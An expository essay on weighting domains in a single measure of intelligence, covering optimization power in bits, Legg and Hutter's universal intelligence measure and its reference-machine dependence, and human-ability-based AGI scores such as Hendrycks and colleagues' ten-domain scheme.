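# Choosing and weighting domains in a single measure of intelligence

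## From optimization in many domains to one intelligence score

Artificial intelligence researchers often define intelligence as the power to reach goals in many different circumstances. The best-known wording comes from Legg and Hutter (2007), who condensed experts' definitions of human intelligence in *Universal Intelligence* into "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". The definition applies to any mind, meaning anything one might want to rank, such as a person, an animal, an AI system or an abstract agent. It also suggests a way to measure intelligence, which is to sort the tasks a mind could face into domains, score the mind in each, and add up the scores. A domain here is a class of tasks that receives one score and one weight.

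Combining performance in many domains into one score is the hard step. A pocket calculator beats every human at arithmetic but fails at everything else. Whether it scores higher than a migrating bird, which can find its way across a continent but can't do arithmetic, depends on how much weight each skill gets, and the definition doesn't specify the weights. Legg and Hutter first encountered this problem in human intelligence testing, since different cultures value different abilities, and they called the question of how to weight performance in different areas "fundamental".

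### Optimization power in bits

Before anyone can combine scores, each domain needs one. Most tests use marks or percentages, which have no obvious meaning outside the test. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Optimization*, proposed a more general unit, based on how small a target a mind manages to hit. Take all the outcomes that could have come about and rank them by the mind's own preferences. Count the outcomes that rank at least as high as the one the mind reached, and divide by the number of all outcomes. A small fraction means that the mind has steered events into a narrow region that it likes. The base-2 logarithm of the inverted fraction gives the mind's optimization power in bits:

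optimization power = log₂ (all outcomes ÷ outcomes at least as good as the one reached)

An outcome among the best 1/256 of the possibilities is therefore worth 8 bits, because 2⁸ = 256. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a 2023 review of such proposals, gives the smaller example of a mind that gets the second-best of eight outcomes, which is in the top quarter and so worth 2 bits. Each further bit halves the fraction, so 20 bits corresponds to roughly one outcome in a million. The logarithm keeps the numbers manageable. To illustrate how large they would otherwise become, Yudkowsky notes in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) that someone shuffling the letters of a book at random would need far more than a trillion attempts to get a play as good as Shakespeare's.

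The calculation needs a preference ordering and some way of measuring the space of outcomes. Yudkowsky used an ordering rather than utilities, the numbers economists use to express how much an agent values each outcome, because average utility gives no common scale for two agents that want different things. As he explained in *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008), one can add 3 to all of an agent's utilities, or multiply them all by 5, and still describe the same preferences. These changes leave the ranking of outcomes the same, so a mind that tries to win at chess and a mind that tries to lose can both score 8 bits, each measured against its own preferences.

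Ranking outcomes requires knowing what the mind wants, and a careless observer can always invent a preference that fits what happened. If a coin is flipped 30 times and the observer supposes that some mind wanted exactly the sequence that came up, the result appears to show 30 bits of optimization. Yudkowsky proposes crediting a system with goals only when doing so shortens the description of what it will do next. Ranks also omit how strongly the mind prefers one outcome to another. The second-best of three outcomes gets the same number of bits whether it is nearly as good as the best or barely better than the worst. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* considers alternatives that include the strength of preferences, but endorses none of them. In one, based on work by John Wentworth, doubling every utility doubles the extra bits that one action gets over another, although the agent would still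 make the same choices.

The space of outcomes causes more difficulty. Counting works for a finite list, but most real outcomes don't form one, so someone has to say how likely each region of outcomes would be if the mind did nothing. The 2023 review calls these probabilities the default distribution. One reader of the review objected that getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, so the same lunch earns very different scores in the two places, and that finding the right default is basically the entire problem. The objection seems right, because the measure gives a definite answer once the default is chosen but offers little help in choosing it.

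Bits also measure how rare a good outcome is, which can differ greatly from how hard people find it to achieve. A commenter called Toby raised this problem with Yudkowsky, using two tasks as an example. In the first, a program must output ten million binary digits that are all the same. Only two strings out of 2^10,000,000 qualify, so success counts as 9,999,999 bits. In the second, the ten million digits must play as a pleasant song when a computer reads them as a music file. Vastly more strings qualify, so success counts for fewer bits, even though the second task takes real skill and a few lines of code solve the first. Yudkowsky answered that the first task looks easy only because a person sees the short program at once. A mind that submitted random strings to a sealed checking device would indeed find the first task harder. His reply is consistent, but it means that bits do not measure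 how much thinking a problem demands.

No one can compute the figure for most tasks of interest, either. Yudkowsky conceded in *Optimization* that measuring it exactly is impossible outside small, formal domains, and he offered it as an ideal for cruder measures to approximate.

### From one domain to many

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky 2013) defines intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", a definition Yudkowsky had already given in 2008. By this definition, a high score in one domain is not enough. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that defeated the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had great optimization power over a chessboard and none over anything else. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but a human engineer can look at both and design a dam with a honeycomb structure. Yudkowsky includes the word "efficient" because he also divides optimization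 power by the resources a mind uses, but this correction does not solve the problem of combining domains.

The key word in the definition, "cross-domain", is also its least precise part. Bits describe one result in one space of outcomes, so they give no way to tell whether a mind with 30 bits in chess and 5 in persuasion is more or less intelligent than a mind with 15 in each. Yudkowsky told readers at the time that he did not equate intelligence with the number of bits exerted in an arbitrary domain. Toby then asked for the set of domains he meant and a worked example of calculating intelligence, not only optimization power.

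### The weighted sum and its four choices

The simplest way to supply what is missing is a weighted sum. If a mind's scores in n domains are s₁ to sₙ, and the weights w₁ to wₙ say how much each domain counts, the total is

S = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

Legg and Hutter's formal measure has this form, except that it sums over infinitely many environments, where an environment is a process that responds to an agent's actions with observations and rewards. They cannot weight all environments equally, because infinitely many equal positive weights would not have a finite total. Equal weights are possible for a short list of domains, but choosing them is still a decision. In *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025) point out that every version of the formula assumes what they call commensurability, meaning that one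 can meaningfully compare and add performances in different environments.

The formula involves four implicit choices: the list of domains, the weights, the units and the aggregation rule. For example, *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) scores AI systems in ten domains of human ability, gives each domain 10 percent of the total, and adds up the results. The paper defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI that matches the range and skill of a well-educated adult, which corresponds to a score of 100 percent. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27 percent and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57 percent.

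Hendrycks and colleagues took their list of domains from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of mental abilities that psychologists built from about a century of test results. Three of the ten equally weighted domains concern memory: working memory, long-term storage and long-term retrieval. Memory therefore makes up 30 percent of the total score, and mathematics 10 percent. Treating memory as one domain would have changed these shares even if all domains were still weighted equally. Motor skill and touch don't count towards the score because the scheme deliberately covers only the mind, not its sensors and limbs.

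Hendrycks and colleagues weighted the domains equally to favour breadth. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that a system scoring 90 percent in processing speed and zero in long-term memory storage gets 9 points from those two domains, the same total that another system gets from 90 percent in knowledge and zero in speed. He thinks the memory failure is much worse, because a system that can't retain anything new lacks something essential to general intelligence. Even someone who disagrees with him about memory can accept that choosing equal weights means taking a view on its importance.

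The choice of units is easier to overlook. A score might be a percentage of tasks solved, a number of bits, or a position relative to other test-takers, as in modern IQ scores. Units interact with weights, because doubling every score in a domain has the same effect on the total as doubling that domain's weight. "Equal weights" therefore has no definite meaning until someone fixes the size of a point in each domain. Raw bits would be a poor common unit for this reason. Achieving the best of eight outcomes scores at most 3 bits, while Toby's string of identical digits scores almost ten million, so a plain sum of the two would depend almost entirely on printing identical digits.

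The sum is only one possible way to combine domain scores. It lets strength in one domain compensate for weakness in another, at a rate that the weights determine. GPT-5 scored zero for long-term memory storage and still reached 57 percent overall. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) criticizes the arithmetic mean because exceptional performance in one domain can hide a complete lack of ability in another. A geometric mean multiplies the scores before taking a root, so a single zero makes the result zero. A vote would count the domains in which each mind does better and ignore by how much.

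*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits the scheme with taking its domains from a theory that the scheme's proponents cannot revise to suit themselves. But it finds that the designers still decide how to adapt human tests to machines, how to weight the domains and how to combine the scores, and it asks them to disclose those decisions.

### Two minds and two domains

A small invented case makes the four choices easier to follow. Minds A and B take tests in two domains, language and spatial tasks, with these results:

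| | Language | Spatial tasks | Total with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mind A | 8 | 2 | 5 |
| Mind B | 4 | 5 | 4.5 |

With a weight of one half on each domain, A's total is ½ × 8 + ½ × 2 = 5 and B's is ½ × 4 + ½ × 5 = 4.5, so A scores half a point higher.

If one mind scores at least as high as another in every domain and higher in at least one, it dominates the other and ranks first under every set of positive weights. Neither A nor B dominates, because A is better with language and B is better with space. A's lead therefore depends on using only these two domains, weighting them equally, treating a point of language as equal to a point of spatial skill, and combining the scores by averaging. A rank reversal occurs when changing any of these choices puts the other mind first, even though neither mind has changed.

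One could also leave such pairs unranked. In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, Yudkowsky allowed that he might "have to be content with a partial ordering among intelligences", which would rank some pairs but not others. He was discussing how to account for resources, but the same possibility arises for minds like A and B, each stronger in a different domain.

### Four views and where they part

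Legg and Hutter give more weight to simpler environments, meaning those that a shorter computer program can describe. Others weight domains by how much they matter to humans. *What is Intelligence?* (2013), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky works, suggests counting science above abstract painting and success in the solar system above success inside a black hole. The ten human abilities of Hendrycks and colleagues also reflect this approach. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) use 1,324 results to infer one capability number for each of 179 AI models and the difficulty of each of 38 benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), without choosing weights by hand. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) reject the single score, arguing that for any formula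 that produces one, another formula about as plausible will produce a very different score.

Part of the disagreement is about what a total would measure. Oldenburg and colleagues distinguish realists, who hold that intelligence is a single capacity that minds have to different degrees, from pluralists, who see many capacities, each bound to the setting in which it developed. They place Legg and Hutter's formula on the realist side. Weighting domains by how much people care about them can largely avoid this dispute, because the total may be useful even if no single capacity lies behind it. Ho and colleagues say that one number does not cleanly capture what AI models can do, but they use one because it is simple and its results agree with experts' impressions.

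The remaining disagreements are narrower, and mathematics or evidence bears on most of them. One is about whether a mind can be good across all possible environments, or only good in some at the expense of others. Others are about what makes two tasks part of one domain, and whether scores from different domains share a unit that would let us add them. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists disagree about whether a single ability explains this general factor. Whether AI systems show a similar pattern, on a scale that humans could share, is a separate question. It also matters how often defensible weightings put different minds first. If they seldom do, the arbitrariness that troubles Chilson and Schwitzgebel matters little in practice. The claim that a machine is smarter than any human may not need a total score, since a machine that outscored every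 person in every domain would come first under any positive weights.

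## Weighting environments by their simplicity

Legg and Hutter wanted a measure that would apply equally to a human, a dog, a fly, a robot and a chat program. Ordinary intelligence tests don't qualify, because their weights reflect the culture of the people who design them. Legg and Hutter wanted a basis that doesn't depend on any species, so they chose computation. All the general models of computation proposed so far can compute the same things, so the concept seems to be a fact of mathematics that any culture could discover. Their measure covers every environment that a computer could simulate, and the length of an environment's program sets its weight.

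### Building the score

The agent and the environment take turns, starting with the environment. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the environment tosses two coins and the agent guesses how many will land heads, earning a dollar for a correct guess. If the coins are fair, the best policy (a rule that picks an action for every possible history) is to guess one head every time. If they are biased, an agent that notices will do better by changing its guess. Almost any game, test or practical problem fits this pattern, because setting an agent a goal only requires deciding what earns a reward.

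The first part of the formula is V, the total reward an agent can expect in an environment. This total depends on how one values early rewards against late ones, since an agent that explores for a long time may overtake one that settles for modest rewards at once. The usual solution is to discount later rewards at a fixed rate, but that rate would be a free parameter, which Legg and Hutter wanted to avoid. They instead admit only environments whose rewards can never add up to more than 1, so V always lies between 0 and 1. This gives all environments a common unit, but only by stipulation. Before weighting, half the available reward in chess counts the same as half the available reward in guessing coin flips.

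The next choice is which environments to include. Legg and Hutter include every environment of this kind for which a program can calculate the probability of each observation and reward from what has happened so far. The environment may still behave randomly, as the coin game does, because only the probabilities have to be computable. Legg and Hutter know of no physical law outside this class, and they consider it the largest reasonable one.

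They choose weights for this infinite class using Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, nearly everyone says 10. A fourth-degree polynomial fits the same four numbers and gives 58 next, but test designers mark 58 as wrong. Giving simple environments more weight rewards agents that use the razor, because agents that expect simple patterns will then do better on average.

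Legg and Hutter use another example to explain why they care about average performance. A man lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or No?" about each, handing over the note after every yes and keeping it after every no. By the thirteenth note any sensible player says yes, but in this game the thirteenth yes gets the player shot. A less intelligent player who missed the pattern might say no and live. They conclude that intelligence means taking the actions most likely to succeed given what one knows, and that a measure should let such actions succeed on average even if they sometimes fail.

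The intelligence measure uses Kolmogorov complexity, written K, to measure an environment's simplicity. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs it on a fixed universal Turing machine, a computer able to run any program. This fixed computer is called the reference machine. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop prints it, while a long random string usually has no description much shorter than itself. The complexity K(μ) of an environment μ is, in essence, the length of the shortest program that describes it.

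The weight of an environment is 2 to the power of −K(μ), so every extra bit halves it. This is also the probability of writing its shortest program by tossing a coin for each bit. No valid program is the beginning of another, which guarantees that all the weights together add up to at most 1. The score of an agent π, which Legg and Hutter write with the Greek letter upsilon, is then

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

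where the sum runs over all the environments in the class.

Suppose one environment has a complexity of 3 and another a complexity of 10. Their weights are 1/8 and 1/1024, so the simpler one counts 128 times as much. An agent that earns the full reward in the complex environment and nothing in the simple one scores 1/1024, or about 0.00098. An agent that earns a hundredth of the reward in the simple environment and nothing in the complex one scores higher, at 0.00125.

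Deep Blue scores low when environments are weighted by simplicity, because the rules of chess take a fairly long program to state and the machine fails at everything else. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude learner that keeps a table of its observations, actions and the rewards that followed. Ninety percent of the time, this learner repeats whatever has worked best; otherwise it acts at random. They find this ranking reasonable because the learner can pick up simple regularities almost anywhere. But a program that could learn only to continue an endless row of 0s or an endless row of 1s would presumably outrank Deep Blue too, and it is harder to accept that such a program is more intelligent.

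*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) states this complaint in general form. Almost all environments have a complexity above 100, yet those with a complexity of 100 or less determine almost the whole score. How serious this is depends on how complicated a 100-bit environment can be. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) generated random environments in BF, a minimal programming language with eight basic commands. They found programs of fewer than five symbols dull, but many environments looked "quite incomprehensible" by a length of about 30 symbols, which is roughly 100 bits. So, at least on that machine, the heavily weighted environments include some that would be too hard for a person.

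Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because no program can find the shortest program for every environment. Legg and Hutter accept this. They offer Υ as a definition and compare it to the mathematical definition of randomness, which practical tests can only approximate.

### What counts as one environment

The formula sums over environments rather than domains in the ordinary sense. An environment is a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward after each history. Two programs that compute the same rule describe the same environment. The sum includes each environment once, with a weight set by its shortest program, so an exact copy of a task does not change the total.

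A near copy of an environment counts as a separate environment. Chess with a mirrored board or slightly smaller rewards, for example, follows a different rule and so has its own weight. A family of similar games has the combined weight of its members. Because program length determines how much each variant counts, nobody has to decide which variants still count as chess, or whether memory is one domain or three. This is an advantage over hand-made lists, as long as program length is itself neutral.

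In a second version of the measure, every program that computes an environment adds to that environment's weight. Legg and Veness built a practical test called the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient, or AIQ, which draws programs at random, runs each one as an environment, and averages the agent's rewards. If ten programs compute the same environment, each adds to the chance of that environment being drawn, and the shortest adds the most. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) similarly defines an environment's weight as a sum over every machine that computes it.

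The change was made because sampling avoids the search for the shortest program, which takes an enormous amount of computation. In the C-test, an earlier test of sequence puzzles, finding the complexity of a single 15-symbol program required running over 2 trillion programs. The two versions are equivalent in theory, but they may not give an environment the same weight, so two closely matched minds could rank in the opposite order when the version changes.

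### A machine for any favourite environment

K depends on the reference machine. Legg and Hutter initially treat this dependence as minor, because any universal machine can run another's programs once it has a compiler to translate them. Switching machines therefore lengthens the shortest program for an environment by at most the length of the compiler, which is the same for every environment and small for reasonable machines.

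However, changing a program's length by only seven bits changes the environment's weight by a factor of 128. If every weight changed by the same factor, rankings would stay the same. But the compiler's length only limits how much each weight can change, and within that limit some environments may gain weight while others lose it.

A one-bit difference in program length can reverse the ranking of minds A and B from the earlier example. On a scale from 0 to 1, A earns 0.8 in the language test and 0.2 in the spatial test, while B earns 0.4 and 0.5. If each test is treated as one environment and all others are left out, A leads by 0.4 in language and B leads by 0.3 in spatial tasks, so A comes first when the two programs are equally long. On a reference machine where the spatial test's program is one bit shorter, that test's weight doubles. B's lead there then counts as 0.6 against A's 0.4, and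 B comes first. Program lengths in two ordinary programming languages could easily differ by more than one bit. As Legg and Veness point out, a machine resembling the language Lisp would give more weight to environments built from lists, and one resembling Prolog would give more to environments built from logical rules.

Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin proved that the effect has almost no limit. In 2009 Hibbard, in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, showed that for any environment one likes there is a reference machine that gives it a weight of one half and leaves next to nothing for the rest. The proof builds the machine. Take an ordinary reference machine, pick an environment to promote and a whole number n, and let the new machine treat its programs like this:

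- The program "1" runs the chosen environment.
- A program that starts with n + 1 zeros runs on the ordinary machine, without those zeros.
- A program that starts with between one and n zeros, followed by a 1, never halts.

The new machine is still universal, since the second rule lets it run everything that the ordinary machine could. The chosen environment now has a program one bit long, so its weight is 1/2. Every other environment needs a program with n + 1 extra zeros. The weights on the ordinary machine added up to at most 1, so the weights of all the other environments now add up to at most 1/2^(n+1), which is 1/2048 when n = 10. The unused weight belongs to programs that never halt. An agent's total is therefore half its score in the chosen environment, plus a remainder that shrinks toward zero as n grows.

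Hibbard's construction gives the following totals for the two minds, with n = 10 and a remainder of less than 0.0005 in every case:

| Environment with the one-bit program | Mind A | Mind B |
|---|---|---|
| Language test | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Spatial test | 0.10 | 0.25 |

The same method works for any two agents. If one earns more reward than the other in even a single environment, a reference machine can be chosen under which it scores higher overall.

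### Heaven, hell and the optimal agent

Six years later, Hutter and Jan Leike showed that the problem also arises at the top of the scale. In 2000 Hutter had defined AIXI, an idealized agent that no physical computer could run exactly. AIXI assigns every computable environment it might be in a starting weight of 2 to the power of −K, updates the weights as observations arrive, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. By construction, it gets the highest possible score if it and the measure use the same reference machine.

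If AIXI and the measure use different machines, AIXI can do almost arbitrarily badly. Leike and Hutter argue for this in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), starting with an environment in which only the first action matters. One action leads to "heaven", a reward of 1 in every later round, and the other leads to "hell", a reward of 0 for ever. (They discount later rewards so that the total can't exceed 1.) Give this environment 99.9 percent of the weight and spread the remaining 0.1 percent over all environments in the usual way. Every computable environment still has some weight, so the new weighting is still universal in the technical sense. Every agent whose first action leads to heaven now scores above 0.999 and every other agent scores below 0.001, so nothing an agent learns or plans afterwards makes much difference.

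Their Corollary 14 applies this construction to AIXI. In the constructed environment, the action AIXI takes first under the ordinary weighting leads to hell, and every other first action leads to heaven. If this environment gets 99 percent of the weight, AIXI scores at most 0.01, while any agent that starts differently scores at least 0.99. AIXI ranks first on one machine and close to last on the other because of a single arbitrary action.

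Corollary 13 keeps the measure fixed and changes the agent. It relies on what Leike and Hutter call a dogmatic prior, which gives heavy weight to an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows some fixed policy but gives no further reward once the agent departs from it. An AIXI with this prior has no reason to depart from the policy unless it expects almost no reward from following it. While it complies, its observations fit the normal environment and the punishing one equally well, so it never learns that the punishment isn't real. If the fixed policy is terrible by ordinary standards, AIXI follows it anyway and scores close to the minimum.

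Corollary 15 applies the same device to the measure. For any policy that a computer could carry out, including "do nothing", there is a weighting under which that policy scores as close to the maximum as one likes. The maximum may be low under that weighting, so an agent that does nothing may earn little, but no other agent would earn much more.

Leike and Hutter constructed a machine on which all agents with a limited lifetime get the same score. The opening digits of each program scramble the agent's actions before they reach the environment. Every possible scrambling has equal weight, so the agent's choice of actions doesn't affect its score.

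The 2007 paper listed "objective" among the measure's virtues. In 2015 Leike and Hutter called the same measure "entirely subjective" and described AIXI as a relative theory that depends on the choice of machine. They also proved that no agent dominates another over all computable environments, so dominance cannot be used to rank agents independently of the weights.

These results are surprising because the same weights work well for prediction. Solomonoff induction is a theoretical method that predicts the next bit of a sequence by giving more credence to shorter programs. Changing the universal machine that runs those programs adds only a limited number of errors. According to *Realism about the external world* (2026), people in this branch of mathematics generally treat the choice of machine as largely insignificant because their theorems hold for every universal machine. In prediction,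 incoming data correct poor initial weights, but the weights in Υ determine how much each environment counts, and data don't correct them.

### The search for a natural machine

A defender can reply that no one would choose such machines. Legg and Hutter had already warned in 2007 that changing the reference machine can reverse the ranking of two agents. They suggested limiting the machine's complexity, for example by restricting its number of internal states and symbols. They expected the choice among simple machines to have only a minor effect on the scores of highly intelligent agents, and they reported that the ranking of their simple example agents wasn't particularly sensitive to natural choices of machine. Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) also mentions picking the universal machine with the fewest states.

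A size limit excludes the worst cases, because a machine that gives a one-bit program to a complicated environment must have a description of that environment built in, which makes the machine large. The limit is less effective against machines built around simple environments, such as the one with heaven and hell, whose rules fit into a sentence. It also wouldn't settle whether A or B ranks higher, since a difference of one bit can reverse their order.

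Legg and Veness tested this expectation by running six agents on random BF environments. The agents ranged from one that acts at random to MC-AIXI, a computable approximation of AIXI. With 100,000 rounds in each environment, the agents finished in the order the researchers expected, with MC-AIXI first. Changing the number of symbols on the tape, swapping the order of observation and reward, and allowing more computation all gave similar results, but MC-AIXI learns slowly and ranked lower with fewer rounds. The results are encouraging, but the evidence is modest because all these variants belong to one family of machines and the researchers checked the ranking against their own view of which agents are smarter. Legg and Veness called the dependence on the reference machine perhaps "the most worrying potential problem" and described their result as one data point.

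They also thought that very powerful agents would score well on any machine if they could train on sample environments before the test. Corollary 14 doesn't contradict this, because the AIXI that goes to hell has had no training. With practice, it would learn which first action to avoid. But a test with practice rewards an agent for adapting to whatever the chosen machine makes common, so the choice of machine still determines what the agents learn.

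Another approach is to look for a natural universal computer by comparing how easily the computers emulate one another. In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, first circulated in 2006, Markus Müller imagined a random process in which one universal computer emulates a second, the second emulates a third, and so on, with each step more likely the shorter the program it requires. If the process had a stationary distribution, meaning long-run probabilities that further steps leave unchanged, computers that others emulate easily would have high probability, and the distribution would be a good candidate for a natural weighting. Müller proved that no such distribution exists for the set of all universal computers. Restricting the process to a smaller set can produce one, but no such set is the natural choice, because relabelling its computers' outputs always gives another set that is equally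 good.

The remaining proposal is to limit compiler length. One could accept a machine only if it and a trusted machine can each run the other's programs with a short compiler. Leike and Hutter calculated how long these compilers would be for their bad machines. For example, a dogmatic machine might keep AIXI to a fixed policy as long as the policy's expected reward is more than a thousandth of the maximum. Running the trusted machine's programs on it takes at most 10 extra bits. The compiler in the other direction is roughly as long as the trusted machine's description of itself plus the policy, which can be very short, such as "do nothing". A limit strict enough to exclude this machine might also exclude many harmless ones. Leike and Hutter also note that the rule only postpones the choice of machine, because someone still has to choose the trusted one.

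### Questions and answers

Hibbard also doubted that simple environments should count for more. Solomonoff induction looks for programs that explain the data and favors short ones. In an intelligence test, however, programs are the questions rather than the answers, and longer programs are harder questions, so they should arguably count for more. Hibbard noted that reviewers had discouraged him from including this argument.

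Legg and Hutter had already partly answered this objection by distinguishing an environment's complexity from its difficulty. An intricate environment with a long program can still give the full reward whatever the agent does, in which case it tests nothing. They consider a problem hard if even its simplest good solution is complex. They weight by the complexity of the environment because an agent applies Occam's razor to its picture of the whole environment, including the parts that don't affect reward.

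This shows that program length is a poor measure of difficulty, but it doesn't refute Hibbard's main point. Occam's razor is a guide to what an agent should believe before it has enough evidence, and it doesn't imply that doing well in a simple world is a greater achievement than doing well in a complicated one. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) also rejects the razor as a motivation for the definition.

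Weights cannot keep rising with difficulty, however, because on an infinite list, weights with a finite total must eventually shrink towards zero. Harder environments could count for more only up to some level of difficulty, which someone would have to choose. Hibbard did not propose reversing the weights. He found that all agents tie in a finite model without a preference for simple environments, and he concluded that a useful measure must favour environments in which the past is a guide to the future. He recommended basing the reference machine on an ordinary numerical programming language. People describe the physical world mostly in numbers, so short programs in such a language would tend to produce environments that resemble the physical world.

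### Repairs and defences since 2015

One repair, proposed in *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, is to drop the reference machine and compare agents in pairs by a kind of vote among environments, without giving them scores. An ultrafilter is a mathematical rule that determines which infinite collections of environments count as a majority. There are many ultrafilters, so one still has to be chosen, and the paper acknowledges that its comparisons are even harder to compute than Legg and Hutter's measure.

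A narrower fix is to restrict the test questions. Every question in the C-test, such as continuing a, d, g, j, has one answer that is much simpler than its rivals. Legg and Hutter credit this design with making the test less sensitive to the reference machine. A moderate change of machine won't turn the right answer into a wrong one, but the design doesn't address the relative weight of easy and hard questions. The C-test also covers only puzzles in which the test-taker's actions don't affect what comes next.

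The most recent defence of the measure is *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper whose authors include both Legg and Hutter. It uses the measure to argue that intelligence forms a continuum from today's systems through human level to AIXI, but says that this use "is not literal". The paper takes from the measure a claim about the limit, that as a set of tasks grows broader, a general learner like AIXI must eventually outperform more specialized learners that have had the same training data. This claim is weaker than a ranking of real minds and doesn't require calculating a score.

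Genewein and colleagues also concede that the choice of universal machine, which theorists often dismiss, may in practice have effects "beyond a theoretical nuisance". For readers who find the class of all computable tasks too broad, they suggest restricting it to tasks of current and future human interest. A strict limit would invalidate many of AIXI's optimality guarantees, but choosing a different reference machine would be a softer restriction. They think the way to do this may be to collect as much data as possible from interesting sources and train an approximate universal predictor on it. The reference machine would then depend on someone's judgment of which sources are interesting, the kind of human decision that Legg and Hutter had turned to computation to avoid.

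## Weighting domains by human abilities and needs

If the weights have to depend on someone's judgment, that judgment can be stated openly. People want a measure of intelligence for practical purposes, such as deciding what work to give a machine or how much to worry about it, so the measure can leave out tasks that nobody cares about. Humans are also the only widely accepted example of general intelligence, so human abilities are an obvious source of domains.

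The AI researcher François Chollet defends this view in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) by comparing intelligence to physical fitness. People who run well also tend to swim well and do more sit-ups, so it makes sense to talk about general fitness. But even a very fit person can't survive on Venus or in interstellar space. Chollet thinks human intelligence is general in the same limited way. People are good at finding the shortest route through a few points on a map, but they do worse at finding the longest route than a simple rule based on picking the farthest point. They pack flat shapes well, solid shapes less well, and four-dimensional shapes hardly at all. He concludes that intelligence is always relative to some range of tasks, and that aiming for intelligence in an absolute sense is a mistake.

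Weights of this kind can come from psychology, from wages, or from the values of whoever is doing the measuring.

### Ten abilities at 10 percent each

Hendrycks and colleagues use psychology. They test their ten domains as follows, with up to 10 points for each:

| Domain | Examples of the tests | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, school-leaving exams, current affairs, popular culture | 8 | 9 |
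| Reading and writing | Missing letters, questions on long documents, essays, proofreading | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Problems from arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Logic puzzles, visual patterns, travel plans, working out what others know | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Reordering lists, recognizing sounds and images, questions about a long film | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recalling names, stories and procedures days later in a new session | 0 | 0 |
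| Long-term memory retrieval | Listing uses of a pencil in a minute, not making up facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Recognizing objects, generating images, mental rotation, mazes | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribing noisy speech, speaking naturally, repeating rhythms | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Reaction time, reading speed, drawing circles with a mouse | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

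Most points depend on passing a threshold. Science, for example, is worth 2 points, and a model gets both by earning top marks on any two of the Advanced Placement exams in physics, chemistry and biology, which American high school students take for college credit. On Raven's matrices, where the test-taker completes a pattern of shapes, a model gets no points for a result below the human median, 1 point from there up to the 90th percentile, and 2 points above that.

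These thresholds also cap the score. GPT-5 already had full marks in mathematics, so a later model would gain no points for proving new theorems. The score is better for testing whether a machine has matched an educated adult than for ranking two machines that both have.

People's scores on reasoning puzzles predict their scores on other mental tests well, which might justify giving reasoning more weight. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that this pattern carries over to AI systems. They weight the ten domains equally to express "agnosticism" about which abilities matter most, and accept that other weights could be reasonable. They also warn that a system could score 90 percent overall while being unable to store any new memories, and recommend reporting the ten domain scores alongside the total.

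In August 2026 the project's website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. The 57 percent is the score of a model from August 2025, so it is weak evidence about current ones. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025), Khoja, who also worked on the definition, estimated a 50 percent chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95 percent by the end of 2028, and an 80 percent chance by the end of 2030. He later wrote that newer models had made him more confident in this forecast.

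Khoja and Hiscott also report that the best models score 15 to 40 points higher on Raven's matrices when they get the puzzles as text instead of pictures. Poor vision therefore lowers a model's reasoning score too. Visual processing has an official weight of 10 percent, but visual working memory adds another 4 and the picture version of the matrices another 2, so vision affects at least 16 percent of the total.

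### Whether memory should count for more than speed

Reynolds, who objects that equal weights let speed make up for missing memory, proposes a replacement. He bases each domain's weight on two numbers. The first is its g-loading, which measures how closely people's results in that domain follow the general factor. The second is a judgment about how much other abilities depend on it. Nobody can build up knowledge without storing it, for instance, whereas a slow thinker can still learn. If g and s are these two numbers, each scaled to add up to 1 across the ten domains, the weight is

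w = λg + (1 − λ)s

Reynolds sets λ between 0.6 and 0.9, so the human test data count for more than the judgment. His example weights are 14 percent for reasoning, 13 each for knowledge and mathematics, 12 for working memory, 12 for reading and writing combined, 8 each for vision and hearing, 7 each for memory storage and memory retrieval, and 6 for speed.

These example weights barely address his own objection. The weight for memory storage falls from 10 percent to 7, so a system that can't retain anything loses fewer points. A system with 90 percent in speed and zero in storage gets 5.4 points from the two domains, and one with the reverse scores gets 6.3. Applying the weights to the published scores raises GPT-4 from 27 percent to about 30, and GPT-5 from 57 to about 64, although GPT-5 scored zero for storage. GPT-5 stays ahead under any positive weights because it scores at least as high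 as GPT-4 in every domain and higher in some.

If memory is essential to general intelligence, a sum that gives it only a moderate weight cannot reflect that. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine whose weakest parts limit its power. A geometric mean would fit that comparison better than the sum they use.

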